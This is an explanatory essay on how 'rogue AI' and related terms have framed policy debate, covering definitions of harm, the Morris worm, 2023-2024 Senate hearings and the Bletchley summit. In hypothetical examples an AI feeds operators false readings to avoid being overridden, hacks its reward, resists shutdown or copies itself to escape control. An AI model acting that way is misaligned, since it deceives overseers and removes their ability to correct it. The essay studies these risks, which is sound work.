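# How the phrase "rogue AI" has been used in policy debate for misuse, malfunction and misalignment

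## The meanings of "rogue" and the kinds of harm it has been used for

"Rogue AI" is an informal name for artificial intelligence (AI) that does harm outside the control of the people responsible for it. Journalists, legislators, security companies and campaigners all use the phrase, often alongside the plainer "out of control", for different kinds of events: a criminal using a chatbot to attack a network, a program malfunctioning, a system producing bigoted text, or a machine pursuing a goal nobody gave it. Different parties are to blame for these events, and each kind calls for different laws. Using one name for them all may draw attention to every kind, or the most frightening may crowd out the rest. The central question in the phrase's history is which of these has happened, and answering it requires some definitions.

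### Five kinds of harm

Misuse is harm that a person does with a working AI system. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that governments initiated at a 2023 summit, calls it "malicious use". *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for the severe risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), gives the example of a system that helps a hacker attack critical infrastructure.

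Malfunction is harm from a system's unintended failure to do what its makers built it to do. Shah and colleagues call such cases "mistakes" and describe an AI agent (a system that uses tools to act with little step-by-step direction) in charge of a power grid. The agent has no information that a transmission line needs maintenance, so it overloads the line, which burns out and causes a power cut.

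In misalignment, the system competently pursues an aim that its developers or users did not intend. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same spot. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and navigated successfully to the old spot, because training had taught it to reach that place rather than to collect the coin.

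Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Bengio and colleagues define it strictly, requiring that there be "no clear path to regaining control". A system that copied itself onto new servers faster than its operators could delete the copies would be an example. They separately list "passive" loss of control, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that nobody is really in control, even though no system resists human control.

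An AI system is biased when it systematically treats some groups worse or unfairly. The usual example, repeated in *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment* (2025), is face recognition that makes more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Bengio and colleagues left bias out of the scope of their edition, and their glossary has no entry for it.

These terms overlap because they describe different things. Misuse, malfunction and misalignment are ways for harm to start, loss of control is a state that any of them might lead to, and bias is a pattern in who gets hurt. A face recognition system that fails on dark skin because its developers trained it on too few dark faces has malfunctioned by the developers' own standard. But if a company that used to prefer men trains a hiring model on its past decisions, the model can learn the same preference without malfunctioning, and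 it would score well when tested against those decisions. More data of the same kind wouldn't remove the bias; somebody has to decide that the old decisions were the wrong target.

Loss of control can also come about in several ways. Misalignment worries researchers most, because a misaligned system might hide what it does or resist shutdown to keep pursuing its aim. Bengio and colleagues say a person could also instruct a system to undermine human control, out of malice or a belief that AI should be free of it. Shah and colleagues imagine a case that combines misalignment and misuse, in which a misaligned system recruits a criminal to smuggle out its weights (the numbers that make up the model).

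Researchers disagree about which of these terms include the others. *The Shadow Self* (2026) defines loss of control as any action by an AI agent that falls outside human ethical norms, and treats misuse, malfunction and misalignment as subtypes. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) instead treats malfunction as a necessary condition for loss of control, and divides malfunction into misalignment and "pure malfunction". A chatbot that insults a user is a case of loss of control under the first definition, but falls far short of it under the definition of Bengio and colleagues.

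The word "control" may be part of the trouble. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that writers rarely establish what control is before they discuss losing it. They propose defining it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it, for example if the food supply is disrupted badly enough.

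### What the word "rogue" adds

A speaker can describe every one of these harms without the word "rogue", which adds the idea of disobeying an authority. The American Heritage Dictionary's *rogue* entry includes the sense "operating outside normal or desirable controls" and illustrates it with a rogue trader at a respectable institution. Merriam-Webster's *Rogue* entry includes rogue cops, and rogue states whose leaders ignore international law. In each case, "rogue" means that the person or state owed obedience to an employer, a police department or the law, and stopped obeying.

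The expression "going rogue" was first used about elephants. In *We're Going Rogue*, a short history of the phrase, Shea finds a head axeman using it about an elephant in the January 1924 issue of *Boys' Life*. Shea also finds it in 1928, when a circus man warned that an elephant that goes rogue "never reforms". "Rogue" alone had been used since at least 1835 for an elephant made violent by injury or separation from its herd. The political sense, a person who does not say or do what is expected, became common much later, partly because of Sarah Palin's 2009 memoir *Going Rogue*.

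However, "rogue" doesn't always imply a disobedient subordinate. American Heritage also lists "rogue tornado", and Merriam-Webster has "rogue wave", and neither a tornado nor a wave serves anyone. In gardening, a rogue is a plant that varies from the standard, and to rogue a bed is to pull such plants out. That sense is close to malfunction. So a journalist may write "rogue AI" and mean only a freak event or a faulty product. But many readers wonder whether an AI system has aims of its own, as they wouldn't with a tornado, so they may still take the phrase to mean disobedience. It would take experiments, rather than dictionaries, to find out which sense they hear.

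Something can be "out of control" without having disobeyed anyone. A lorry with failed brakes is out of control, and so is an industry that regulators have stopped watching, or a race in which each company releases models before it can test them because its rivals do. The phrase suggests that somebody had control or could have had it, and Chin and colleagues note that some writers reject "loss of control" because they think people never had control in the first place. But "out of control" doesn't identify a culprit, so a listener can still blame a company or a government, whereas "rogue AI" identifies the AI as the culprit.

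### Rogue programs before rogue AI

By the late 1980s, journalists were using "rogue" to describe computer viruses. Time's *Invasion of the Data Snatchers*, a 1988 report on infections that had hit an estimated 250,000 computers in nine months, calls the viruses "rogue programs". One of them was a clear case of misuse. Two brothers with a computer shop in Lahore admitted putting it on disks they sold to tourists, in order to punish the trade in bootleg software.

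The most famous rogue program of that year is harder to classify. In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a 23-year-old graduate student at Cornell, released a self-copying program, or worm, onto Arpanet, a network that connected universities, companies and military bases. Markoff (1988) calls it "the rogue program" and sometimes just "the rogue" in *The Computer Jam*, his account for the *New York Times*. Morris meant the worm to spread quietly and hide, to prove that it could be done. Each copy checked whether the worm was already on a new computer, and stayed away if it was. Morris foresaw that a defender might fake that answer, so he had the worm copy itself anyway one time in ten. That rate was far too high, and copies piled up by the hundreds or thousands on each machine and jammed the network.

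Morris's worm was a case of misuse, since he broke into other people's computers, and also of malfunction, since the program failed to go unnoticed, the one thing he had built it to do. The computer expert John Shoch told Markoff that someone had "misused and abused the tool". At Xerox, Shoch had helped develop worms that carried messages, looked for broken machines and ran large computations at night. Markoff wrote that Morris's worm was "an illicit version" of this helpful kind of software. It ran without permission, so the sense of "rogue" that applies to traders and policemen fits quite well, except that it was Morris, rather than the program, who had escaped authority.

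Other reporters described the program as out of control. The Los Angeles Times' *Containing Computer Virus* has "Runaway 'Worm'" in its headline and opens with a San Diego linguist who killed the program on his computer and watched it reappear. Whichever word was used, officials looked for a person to hold responsible. In June 1989 *Computer Security*, a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that the lack of federal statutes aimed at such incidents hindered prosecution, and recorded that agencies had set up emergency response centres and issued ethics statements. The next year *Is Your System Safe?* (Hayes, 1990) reported that Morris, the programmer, had been convicted for creating "a rogue computer program" that had disabled as many as 3,000 machines. *Rogue programs* (Hoffman, 1990) grouped viruses, worms and Trojan horses under that title.

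Computer viruses also show that software can escape everyone's control without causing disaster. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) draws this analogy, noting that viruses have long spread in large numbers, almost irreversibly, and the internet has not collapsed.

In finance, "rogue" referred to a human trader, and the word fits trading software poorly. *The HAL dilemma* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, rejects the label for the high-frequency trading algorithms that set off the "Flash Crash", a sudden fall in the market. It calls them "obedient AIs" because they were pursuing speed and profit, as their owners had instructed. The harm it describes is a simple form of misalignment, in which the instructions left out something that people cared about.

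In fiction, the machine itself became the culprit, but only gradually. Columbia University's computer security lecture slides, *Viruses, Worms, and Trojan Horses*, quote David Gerrold's 1972 novel *When Harlie Was One*, in which a program named VIRUS dials telephone numbers at random until it finds another computer to enter. A man wrote that program and charged money for the cure. Better-known cases are HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and Skynet, the system that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. According to the Brookings commentary, HAL kills the crew because it follows the logic of its mission, while Skynet protects itself against people, so only Skynet would count as rebelling.

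### One headline, several stories

Take an invented headline, "Rogue AI hits water utility", over a report that 40,000 homes lost their water overnight.

The incident might be a case of misuse, in which an extortion gang used an AI agent to find a way into the utility's network and close the valves, and the agent did as it was told. The gang would then be mainly to blame, though the utility that left its network open and the developer whose model helped may share some of the blame. The response would include police work, better network security and the measures that Shah and colleagues propose against misuse, such as training models to refuse harmful requests, monitoring for suspicious use and restricting dangerous abilities to vetted users.

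Alternatively, the utility might have bought an AI system to run its pumps, and the system might have shut the mains because a failed pressure sensor gave it a false reading. No one intended harm. Investigators would ask who tested the product, who sold it, and who let it act without a backup. For such malfunctions, Shah and colleagues recommend fairly ordinary safety engineering: staged deployment, separate checks on each action, and keeping AI away from situations with extreme stakes. A legislator might add rules on product liability.

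In the misalignment version, every part worked. The utility gave the system the goal of cutting its electricity bill, so the system lowered the pressure at night. Operators overrode it whenever they saw the pressure drop, and it began to send them old, normal readings, which nobody had asked it to do. Blame falls on the developer, who sold a system whose behaviour it could not predict, and on the managers who set such a crude goal, but neither did anything like what the gang did. The remedy starts with better oversight in training. In case that fails, Shah and colleagues would treat the system as an untrusted insider, with close monitoring and limited access. If the operators then could not lock it out of the pumps, the case would also be one of loss of control.

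Suppose also that the pressure fell mostly in a poor district because the system had learned from the utility's records, which showed few complaints from there. This would be bias resulting directly from the data, and readers could not learn of it from the headline.

Misjudging which kind of harm "rogue AI" refers to can do damage, because a remedy for one kind sometimes makes another worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current techniques for aligning AI plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, although they think alignment without this side effect is possible in principle. A system that reliably does what its operator wants is more useful to an operator with bad aims. A legislator who mistakes a case of misuse for misalignment, and demands more obedient systems, may therefore make misuse easier.

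### Narrow and broad definitions

A narrow definition would reserve "rogue AI" for the system that falsified its readings, and perhaps only for the case where the operators can't regain control of the pumps, which is misalignment leading to loss of control. A broad definition also includes the cases involving the gang and the broken sensor.

Security companies favour the broad meaning. In 2024 Trend Micro published a series of posts that define rogue AI as systems that "act against the interests of their creators, users, or humanity in general". The first post opens by comparing AI to a caged bear, an image borrowed from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whose own account of rogue AI reached the US Senate in 2023. It then sorts rogue AI by type. A "malicious" rogue is one that an attacker installs on someone else's computers, and the company says it "is doing what it was designed to do".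 A "subverted" rogue is an existing system that an attacker has redirected, for instance by hiding instructions in text it reads. "Accidental" rogues come from human error or the limits of the technology. Trend Micro writes that when an office chatbot reveals individual salaries, "it has gone rogue", and mentions HAL and Skynet under the same heading.

Applied to the water utility, this scheme puts the gang's agent among the malicious rogues and both the broken sensor and the false readings among the accidental ones. It doesn't distinguish malfunction from misalignment, but it has two categories for attacks. That is reasonable for a company whose customers want protection from attackers, and each type has its own remedy: resource monitoring for accidental rogues, data and network protection for malicious ones, and authorisation and content filters for subverted ones. However, Trend Micro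 applies the categories inconsistently. Its first post lists hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) among the failings of accidental rogues, but a later one says that common hallucinations don't count. In the fourth post, Trend Micro says it considers humans "the main intentional cause of Rogue AI", which makes most deliberate cases misuse.

Others in the security industry use the term at least as broadly. Netwrix, another security vendor, applies it to any system operating outside its intended scope, whether through tampering, misconfiguration or unapproved behaviour. Built In's *Can Rogue AI Become a Threat to Cybersecurity?* adds bias as a cause and recommends training users to keep it from "turning the system rogue".

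"There is no such thing as rogue AI," Kranz writes in *What Trend Micro gets wrong about Rogue AI*, only tools that serve both attack and defence. He adds that Trend Micro has a commercial interest in talking up the threat. That seems right, because the market for security products grows as more failures count as security threats. His claim that AI is only a tool fits the gang, who misused one, but it is little help to the operators with the false readings.

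### Framing, and what evidence can show about it

A frame is a way of presenting an issue that suggests what the problem is, who caused it and what people should do about it. The headline "Rogue AI hits water utility" presents an AI as both the problem and its cause, so the remedy is presumably to control the AI. The same event could be reported as "Gang cuts off water to 40,000 homes". Both headlines could be accurate, but they would lead readers to look for different remedies.

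Whether these word choices have influenced politics is a separate question from what speakers meant by them. A hearing transcript can show which harm a speaker meant, often because the speaker gives an example or asks for a particular law a sentence later, but not whether anyone in the room changed their mind or what the senators would have discussed otherwise.

Counts of news stories or online searches track attention over time. They can show, for instance, whether coverage of bias fell in the months when coverage of catastrophe rose. They are weak evidence about causes, because much else happens in the same months, and any ambiguity in the search term carries over into the count. A count of "rogue program" in newspapers from November 1988 would include many stories about Morris's worm, but someone would have to read them to tell whether they were about misuse or malfunction.

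Researchers can test the effect of wording by assigning people at random to read different versions of a text. Half might read the rogue AI headline and half the one about the gang, and all of them then say who is to blame, or how much they worry about bias. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference between the groups' answers comes from the wording, provided the groups are large enough. Such experiments give the best available evidence of cause, but they only show how people answer questions soon after reading one short text. The results may not apply to a Senate committee choosing its hearings for the year.

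## The Senate hearings of May and July 2023

### The pause letter and Bengio's essay

In the spring of 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, two texts by people worried about catastrophe used the phrases "out of control" and "rogue AI" in different senses. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about the risks of powerful technologies, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter used "out-of-control" to describe a race between laboratories to build "ever more powerful digital minds" that not even their creators could reliably control. Because it blamed competition between companies, it proposed remedies that would bind all of them at once, either a public and verifiable pause or, if that could not be arranged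 quickly, a government moratorium.

The letter also asks whether people should let machines flood them with propaganda, automate away all the jobs and "risk loss of control of our civilization". The words "bias" and "discrimination" do not appear in its text, although its references include a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models co-written by Margaret Mitchell, a witness at a later hearing. At least some journalists continued to use "out of control" to describe the race, as in *Tech leaders urge a pause in the out-of-control artificial intelligence race* (2023), a headline from GBH, a public broadcaster in Boston. A year later, Aguirre (2024), writing on behalf of the institute in *The Pause Letter*, still referred to an "out-of-control and unregulated race".

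Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist whose research helped make today's AI possible, signed the letter, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, an announcement by Mila, the institute he founded. His essay from that spring, *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, is more about machines than companies. It defines a "potentially rogue AI" as an autonomous system that could behave in ways "catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humans". Unlike a rogue trader, such a system need not disobey anyone. A lending program that turns down more black applicants than white ones is not rogue under this definition, because the harm is not on that scale. Neither is a chatbot that tells a terrorist how to make a weapon, because the terrorist is the one who acts.

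Bengio argues that brains are biological machines, so a computer could in principle learn as well as people do. It would then overtake them, because it could copy itself, pool what the copies learned and read the whole internet. Researchers already know how to train systems to pursue goals, and if a superintelligent system's goals did not strictly include the well-being of humanity, people might be in its way. Bengio imagines someone asking an AI to fix climate change, and the AI designing a virus that kills much of the human population because humans are the main obstacle. He grants that such harm may never happen and that researchers may learn to align these systems. But he says that nobody knows how to do it yet, and that a slight misalignment could matter a great deal in a system far more powerful than people.

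The first route to a rogue AI in the essay is misuse rather than misalignment, because the machine does what its maker wants. Under the heading "Genocidal Humans", Bengio describes someone with the skill and equipment to deliberately build a rogue AI whose goal is to destroy humanity. He considers this the fastest route. People who want to kill on that scale are rare, and they generally lack the means; a nuclear bomb takes huge capital and expertise and destroys one city. A public recipe for a rogue AI would remove that limit. He doubts that developers' safeguards are enough, because users found ways within months to get around ChatGPT's restrictions on racist and violent speech.

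In the other routes, nobody intends the harm. An army might build an agent to destroy the enemy's computers, and the agent might start treating the enemy's people as obstacles. A system might find a way to cheat for its reward, as an addict does, and then put getting more of it above everything else. Bengio compares this to a company that pollutes and pays the fine because breaking the law is cheaper. Competition between companies and between armies might also favour the most autonomous designs without anyone planning it.

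To reduce the number of genocidal people, he proposes mental health care for everyone, better education and much less inequality. To prevent accidental rogues, he proposes more safety research and a ban on giving autonomy to very powerful systems, which would also make deliberate rogues harder to build. Using one name for all these cases is reasonable if the main concern is the outcome, since a city attacked by an autonomous system needs much the same defence whoever caused the attack. It is less useful for prevention, because the causes need different remedies, and mental health care, for example, does not correct a badly chosen training goal.

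Bengio mentions bias at the start of the essay, but it is not his subject. He describes it as a harm that most people agree governments should regulate, and contrasts it with loss of control, about which AI scientists disagree profoundly. He also acknowledges that some people think the catastrophic risks draw attention away from harms that are already occurring.

### How often each word came up

On 16 May and 25 July 2023 the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law held hearings on how to regulate AI. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired both, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was the senior Republican. The two later wrote a bill on risk evaluation, and both had a part in the "Rogue AI" hearing of 2026. The May witnesses were Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus,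 a critic of current AI and emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience. The July witnesses were Bengio; Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley; and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic.

The counts below come from a reading of the official transcripts of the May and July hearings, both titled *Oversight of A.I.* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024) but with different subtitles. They cover everything spoken at the hearings, including quotations, and count hyphenated forms such as "out-of-control". They exclude the witnesses' written statements and related words such as "discriminates".

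| Word | 16 May | 25 July |
|---|---|---|
| "rogue" | 0 | 9 (Bengio 4, Blumenthal 3, Amodei 1, Russell 1) |
| "out of control" | 0 | 3 (all Blumenthal) |
| "bias" or "biases" | 15 (Montgomery 5, Marcus 4, Senators Padilla 2, Welch 2 and Booker 1, a cloned voice 1) | 3 (Amodei 2, Russell 1) |
| "discrimination" | 3 (Blumenthal 2, the cloned voice 1) | 1 (Bengio) |

Speakers said "bias" or "discrimination" about six times an hour in the May hearing and fewer than twice an hour in the July one. The May hearing was also longer, at nearly three hours compared with two and a quarter, but that explains only a little of the difference in total mentions.

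"Bias" was also ambiguous in the hearings, though less so than "rogue". In May it mostly meant unfair treatment. Montgomery wanted companies to test high-risk systems for it. Cory Booker of New Jersey connected it with algorithms that fail to advertise opportunities in certain zip codes, and Alex Padilla of California connected it with a technology workforce that doesn't reflect the country. Marcus sometimes used the word for the slant that a model picks up from its training data and passes on to its users' opinions. Amodei's phrase "political bias" in July fits this second meaning.

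Five of the nine uses of "rogue" in July referred to people, groups or countries. Blumenthal asked about "rogue nations" and "rogue actors". Amodei worried that a "rogue organization" might steal a model, and Bengio worried that a "rogue actor" might evade one country's rules by working in another. The other four uses, three of them by Bengio, referred to AI, but none clearly meant misalignment alone.

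Blumenthal used "out of control" to describe the machine, whereas the Future of Life Institute had used it to describe the race to develop AI. He called that race a "gold rush" without enough law enforcers.

Word counts miss harms that people describe in other terms. In July, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee complained that the country singer Martina McBride had refreshed a Spotify playlist 13 times before it offered a song by a woman. Her complaint was about bias, but it adds nothing to the July count of that word. A word can also come up often without becoming a main topic. Near the end of the May hearing, Hawley listed the harms he had noted and asked whether he had missed anything. His list was lost jobs, invasion of privacy, manipulation of behaviour and opinions, and the possible degradation of elections. It left out extinction and bias, although the word "bias" had come up 14 times by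 then. The law firm Akin Gump (2023) sent out a summary that day that also left bias out of the main concerns, which were intellectual property, disinformation, consumer privacy, and economic and job security.

### May: extinction becomes unemployment

Blumenthal opened the May hearing with a recording in what sounded like his own voice. It contained the hearing's first mention of bias, with references to "algorithmic biases" and the "deepening of societal inequalities". He then revealed that software had cloned the voice from his speeches and that ChatGPT had written the words. When he asked ChatGPT why it had picked those themes, its answer cited his record on consumer protection and civil rights.

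Blumenthal used the recording to illustrate another harm, misuse. He asked what would have happened if the voice had endorsed a Ukrainian surrender or Vladimir Putin's leadership. He then listed harms that people had already seen, including disinformation, housing discrimination, harassment of women and impersonation fraud. He said that perhaps his "biggest nightmare" was the loss of millions of jobs, which AI could cause while working as intended. His opening did not discuss systems that escape control.

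Blumenthal's fear about jobs also shaped the best-known exchange of the day. He quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's "continued existence", and suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs". The words "continued existence" are hard to read as a reference to employment, but Altman answered about jobs too. He said that GPT-4 was "a tool, not a creature", that it would eliminate some jobs entirely and that the new ones would be much better. Montgomery also answered about jobs, and described IBM's training programmes.

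Marcus returned to the question of Altman's worst fear, saying that it was not employment and that Altman "never told us what his worst fear actually is". Altman replied that his worst fears were that "we, the field, the technology, the industry" would "cause significant harm to the world", which "could happen a lot of different ways". He said that if the technology went wrong, it could go "quite wrong".

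Altman's answer about his "worst fear" did not specify a harm. It could cover a company whose model helped a terrorist, a faulty medical chatbot or a machine that nobody could switch off. No one pressed him further. Blumenthal thanked the companies for coming, and Hawley began to ask about elections. Others later cited Altman's words in support of different concerns. In July, Bengio spoke of threats to democracy, national security and "our collective future", then quoted Altman as saying that the technology could go "terribly wrong", a slightly stronger phrase than the original. In September 2024, Blumenthal quoted the "worst fear" to introduce a complaint about companies that cut corners on safety.

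John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked about extinction. He told the witnesses to assume that "a berserk wing of the artificial intelligence community" might use AI, intentionally or not, to kill everyone, and asked each of them for two or three reforms. The threat in his question was a group of people, so he was asking about misuse or recklessness. Montgomery proposed that companies disclose their training data and assess the impact of high-risk uses, which would do little to stop people intent on killing. Marcus suggested a safety review like the one for new drugs, an agency that could recall products, and money for safety research. Altman wanted a licensing agency, independent audits, and safety tests "focused on what you said in your third hypothesis", meaning the berserk wing. His example was a test of whether a model could copy itself and escape "into the wild", so his answer was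 partly about a model escaping human control, although Kennedy had asked about dangerous people.

The exchange also shows that politicians could discuss human extinction without using the word "rogue" and still be imprecise.

Talk of catastrophe did not crowd out other harms that day. "We've hardly talked at all about long-term risk," Marcus said towards the end. Altman agreed that most of the time had gone to current risks and thought this appropriate, but asked the senators to make time for long-term risks too. Montgomery, who opposed a new AI agency, came closest to making the distraction claim. She said she didn't want to slow down regulation of "real risks right now", and when Peter Welch of Vermont asked about the perils of an agency, she named the risk of not holding companies accountable for harms they were already causing. However, she was worried about the delay from setting up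 a new institution and did not mention talk of catastrophe as a cause.

### July: who or what is out of control

Blumenthal opened the July hearing by saying that people at home in Connecticut kept calling AI "scary". He said the science-fiction image of a device "out of control, autonomous, self-replicating" held their attention. In the same sentence, he mentioned pandemic viruses and other evils, "purposely engineered by people or simply the result of mistakes". He began with loss of control and then included misuse and malfunction, so a listener could not tell which he most wanted to prevent.

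His next two examples were also hard to classify. One was a device "programmed to resist any turning off", which implies a programmer who wanted it that way. The other was an AI that begins a nuclear response to an attack that never happened, which would be a malfunction with no person in a position to question the false alarm. He then returned to an earlier fear, saying that the dangers were "not just extinction but loss of jobs". He did not mention bias or discrimination. The laws he proposed included licences for high-risk development, independent testing, limits on the use of AI in elections and nuclear warfare, and labels on AI-generated content.

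Bengio arranged the risks by time, from "immediate ones like discrimination" through disinformation to a future loss of control over superhuman AI. He said the severe risks could arise intentionally, if malicious people used AI for harm, or unintentionally, if a system developed strategies "misaligned with our values and norms". This is the distinction between misuse and misalignment, and he proposed policies for each. Governments could limit who has access to powerful systems, which mainly addresses misuse, and could make sure that systems act as intended, which addresses misalignment. They could also limit a system's intellectual power and its scope for acting in the world, which would reduce both risks.

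He did not make this distinction when he discussed "rogue AIs". He asked for research on countermeasures against them "because no regulation is going to be perfect". Later he estimated that good regulation could cut the probability of a rogue AI "by maybe a factor of 100", but he did not explain the figure. He said some risk would remain, especially from "bad actors that don't follow the rules anyways". As in his essay, the term could refer to a machine with a malicious owner or to one that no one had meant to be dangerous. The difference may not matter much for the defensive research he was proposing.

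Russell used the phrase once, in a narrower sense, and seems to have meant criminals. "I also want to mention, on rogue AI, right, the bad actors," he said, and proposed computers that would run a program only after proving it safe, which would make it harder for malicious people to get around controls. He had spent the previous decade on misalignment, but for that problem he used the word "control". In his opening remarks he compared it to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for, and gave the example of social media algorithms that learned to manipulate people because their objective was to maximise clicks.

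Blumenthal came closest to Bengio's subject in his second round of questions. He said superhuman AI might develop a pandemic virus "on its own", decide "on its own" that Joe Biden should not be the next president, or decide "on its own" to contaminate Washington's water supply. The repeated phrase rules out a human culprit. But when he asked for countermeasures, he included dangers from "malign actors or mistakes by AI or malign operation of AI itself", which are misuse, malfunction and misalignment respectively. He evidently could tell the three apart, and he proposed that one new body handle them all.

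In his closing advice to Hawley, Amodei recommended a system of tests and audits as a "scaffolding" for many different concerns, from misinformation to biological weapons to models that copy themselves. A government that learned to test for one danger could then add tests for others. He did not mention bias here, though he had listed it among the short-term risks in his opening remarks.

### Whether the witnesses decided the subject

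The subcommittee invited different witnesses in May and July, which may explain why the table seems to show talk of rogue machines displacing talk of bias.

Apart from the cloned voice, everyone who said "bias" in May was absent in July. Other witnesses had replaced Montgomery and Marcus, and Padilla, Welch and Booker did not attend. Attendance fell from thirteen senators to five. The word could therefore have become rarer even if no one had lost interest in the harm. Biological weapons were discussed more in July. Altman had mentioned "novel biological agents" once in May, as a possible threshold for licensing. In July Amodei devoted most of his opening remarks to biological weapons, because his company had spent six months studying whether AI could help people make them, and they came up repeatedly for the rest of the hearing.

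Blumenthal attended both hearings, so his remarks are the best evidence of whether a single speaker's emphasis changed. He spoke of housing discrimination in May and of devices out of control in July. But he said the July witnesses' written testimony had reinforced the public's nightmares, which suggests that the choice of witnesses also influenced him.

The senators set the agenda, however. Amodei and Russell both listed bias first among the risks before turning to something else, and Russell said he was happy to discuss any item on his list, but no senator asked him about bias. The July questions started with threats to elections and went on to Google's stake in Anthropic, fake videos, telephone scams, privacy and musicians' income. Hawley later spent several minutes on Taiwan's chip factories and on Kenyan workers who had screened violent text for ChatGPT for an average of $1.46 to $3.74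 an hour. In May, too, the chairman chose to ask about jobs when he questioned a witness who had called superhuman AI a threat to humanity's existence.

Blumenthal and Hawley also led the subcommittee that invited the witnesses, so the choice of witnesses may reflect what the two senators already wanted to talk about. The transcripts don't show which effects came from the witnesses and which from the senators' own interests.

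The same subcommittee heard another panel on 12 September 2023. *Oversight of AI* (2023), a summary by the lobbying firm Tiber Creek Group, lists the topics as oversight, content moderation, children's safety, national security, the workforce, competition and intellectual property. It does not list bias or loss of control.

The hearing of 17 September 2024 is a more interesting comparison because the panel was mixed. The senators wanted people with "firsthand experience in the industry", according to *Blumenthal and Hawley to Hold Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, from the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal. They invited William Saunders, who had resigned from OpenAI's team for controlling future AI, and Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board. They also invited David Evan Harris, who had worked on elections and responsible AI at Meta, and Mitchell, who researches the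 ethics of AI and the data behind it. If having a specialist present were enough to get a harm discussed, bias should have come up often.

In the opening statements and the first questions from Blumenthal and Hawley, published in *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024), nobody said "rogue", "out of control" or "discrimination". Mitchell said "biases" once, about training data, and Harris said "biased" once, about systems that make decisions about people's lives. Mitchell did describe discrimination in other words. She had helped invent model cards, documents in which developers report, among other things, how well a system works for groups it might treat unfairly. But Blumenthal's first questions were to Harris, about shrinking safety teams, and to Toner, about OpenAI, and Hawley questioned only Toner.

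Artificial general intelligence, AI roughly as capable as a person, got far more attention. Toner and Saunders both said that some people in the industry thought it might be only a few years away. Blumenthal's opening statement moved from misuse, such as election interference, sexual deepfakes and voice fraud, to a machine that could deceive people and have "a mind of its own" in war. The trade publication TechTarget put general intelligence first in a heading about the insiders' concerns. Nobody used the word "rogue" in any of this, so fears of a runaway machine can evidently dominate a hearing without it. At the July 2023 hearing, speakers used the word about AI only four times in more than two hours, which was probably too rare to have affected the direction of the discussion.

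The 2024 witnesses agreed more easily on remedies. Saunders told the senators that the panel's specific worries might differ but that they could "find common ground in addressing them". Toner recommended transparency rules, independent audits and whistleblower protection, and argued that these would help with existing harms as well as with more powerful systems. Mitchell also supported protecting whistleblowers and asked for disclosure rules of her own. This agreement is the best argument in any of the hearings for dealing with different harms together, since an audit law could help against both bias and loss of control. But it would help against bias only if auditors had to check how a system treats different groups, as Mitchell's model cards do. A law that required only tests for self-copying and weapons would not stop the lending program from turning people down.

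## "AI safety" as a label for bias, misuse and loss of control, 2023 to 2025

Less than two months after the Senate subcommittee's September 2023 hearing, the British and American governments each announced an institute for "AI safety". Like "rogue AI", the phrase covered several harms, and officials at first used it for bias as well as misuse and loss of control. By June 2025 both governments had removed "safety" from the institutes' names, and the British government had announced that its institute would not focus on bias. Official papers record each step, so it is possible to examine more closely how a shared label affects the way governments treat the harms it covers.

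### The Bletchley summit

The British government hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. *AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), a guide to the event, acknowledged that AI safety had no "universally agreed definition" and suggested defining it very broadly, as preventing and mitigating harms from AI, deliberate or accidental, to anyone from one person to the whole world. That definition includes harm from a biased lending program.

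The same guide then limited the summit to "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and focused it mainly on two risks, misuse and loss of control. Officials wrote that they did not mean to minimise bias, discrimination, misinformation or mass automation. They considered these "best addressed by the existing international processes", such as those at the OECD and the Council of Europe, and by each country's own policies.

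On 30 October more than 100 organisations, academics and campaigners objected to the summit in an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. The TUC, Britain's trade union federation, coordinated the letter with the campaign groups Connected by Data and Open Rights Group, and the signatories included Amnesty International and Mozilla. They called the summit "overly focused on speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" of frontier systems. They wrote that the harms were already happening for many millions of people, such as workers fired by algorithm and borrowers unfairly profiled by postcode.

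This was a version of the distraction claim, but the signatories objected at least as strongly to who was invited. The summit had room for about 100 participants, and they complained that the companies building frontier systems were shaping the rules while the people most affected had no say, so a broader agenda with the same guests would not have satisfied them. They also wanted to keep the word "safe", but disagreed with the government about how much it should cover. Making AI "truly safe", they wrote, meant tackling present harms, and success would "lay the foundations for managing future risks".

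The summit's main product was *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), which the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, agreed. An early paragraph lists human rights, fairness, "bias mitigation" and privacy among the matters that need attention, and calls them all "critically important". "Safety" is a separate item in that list. The next paragraph attributes the "particular safety risks" of frontier AI to "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control". It adds that the countries are especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

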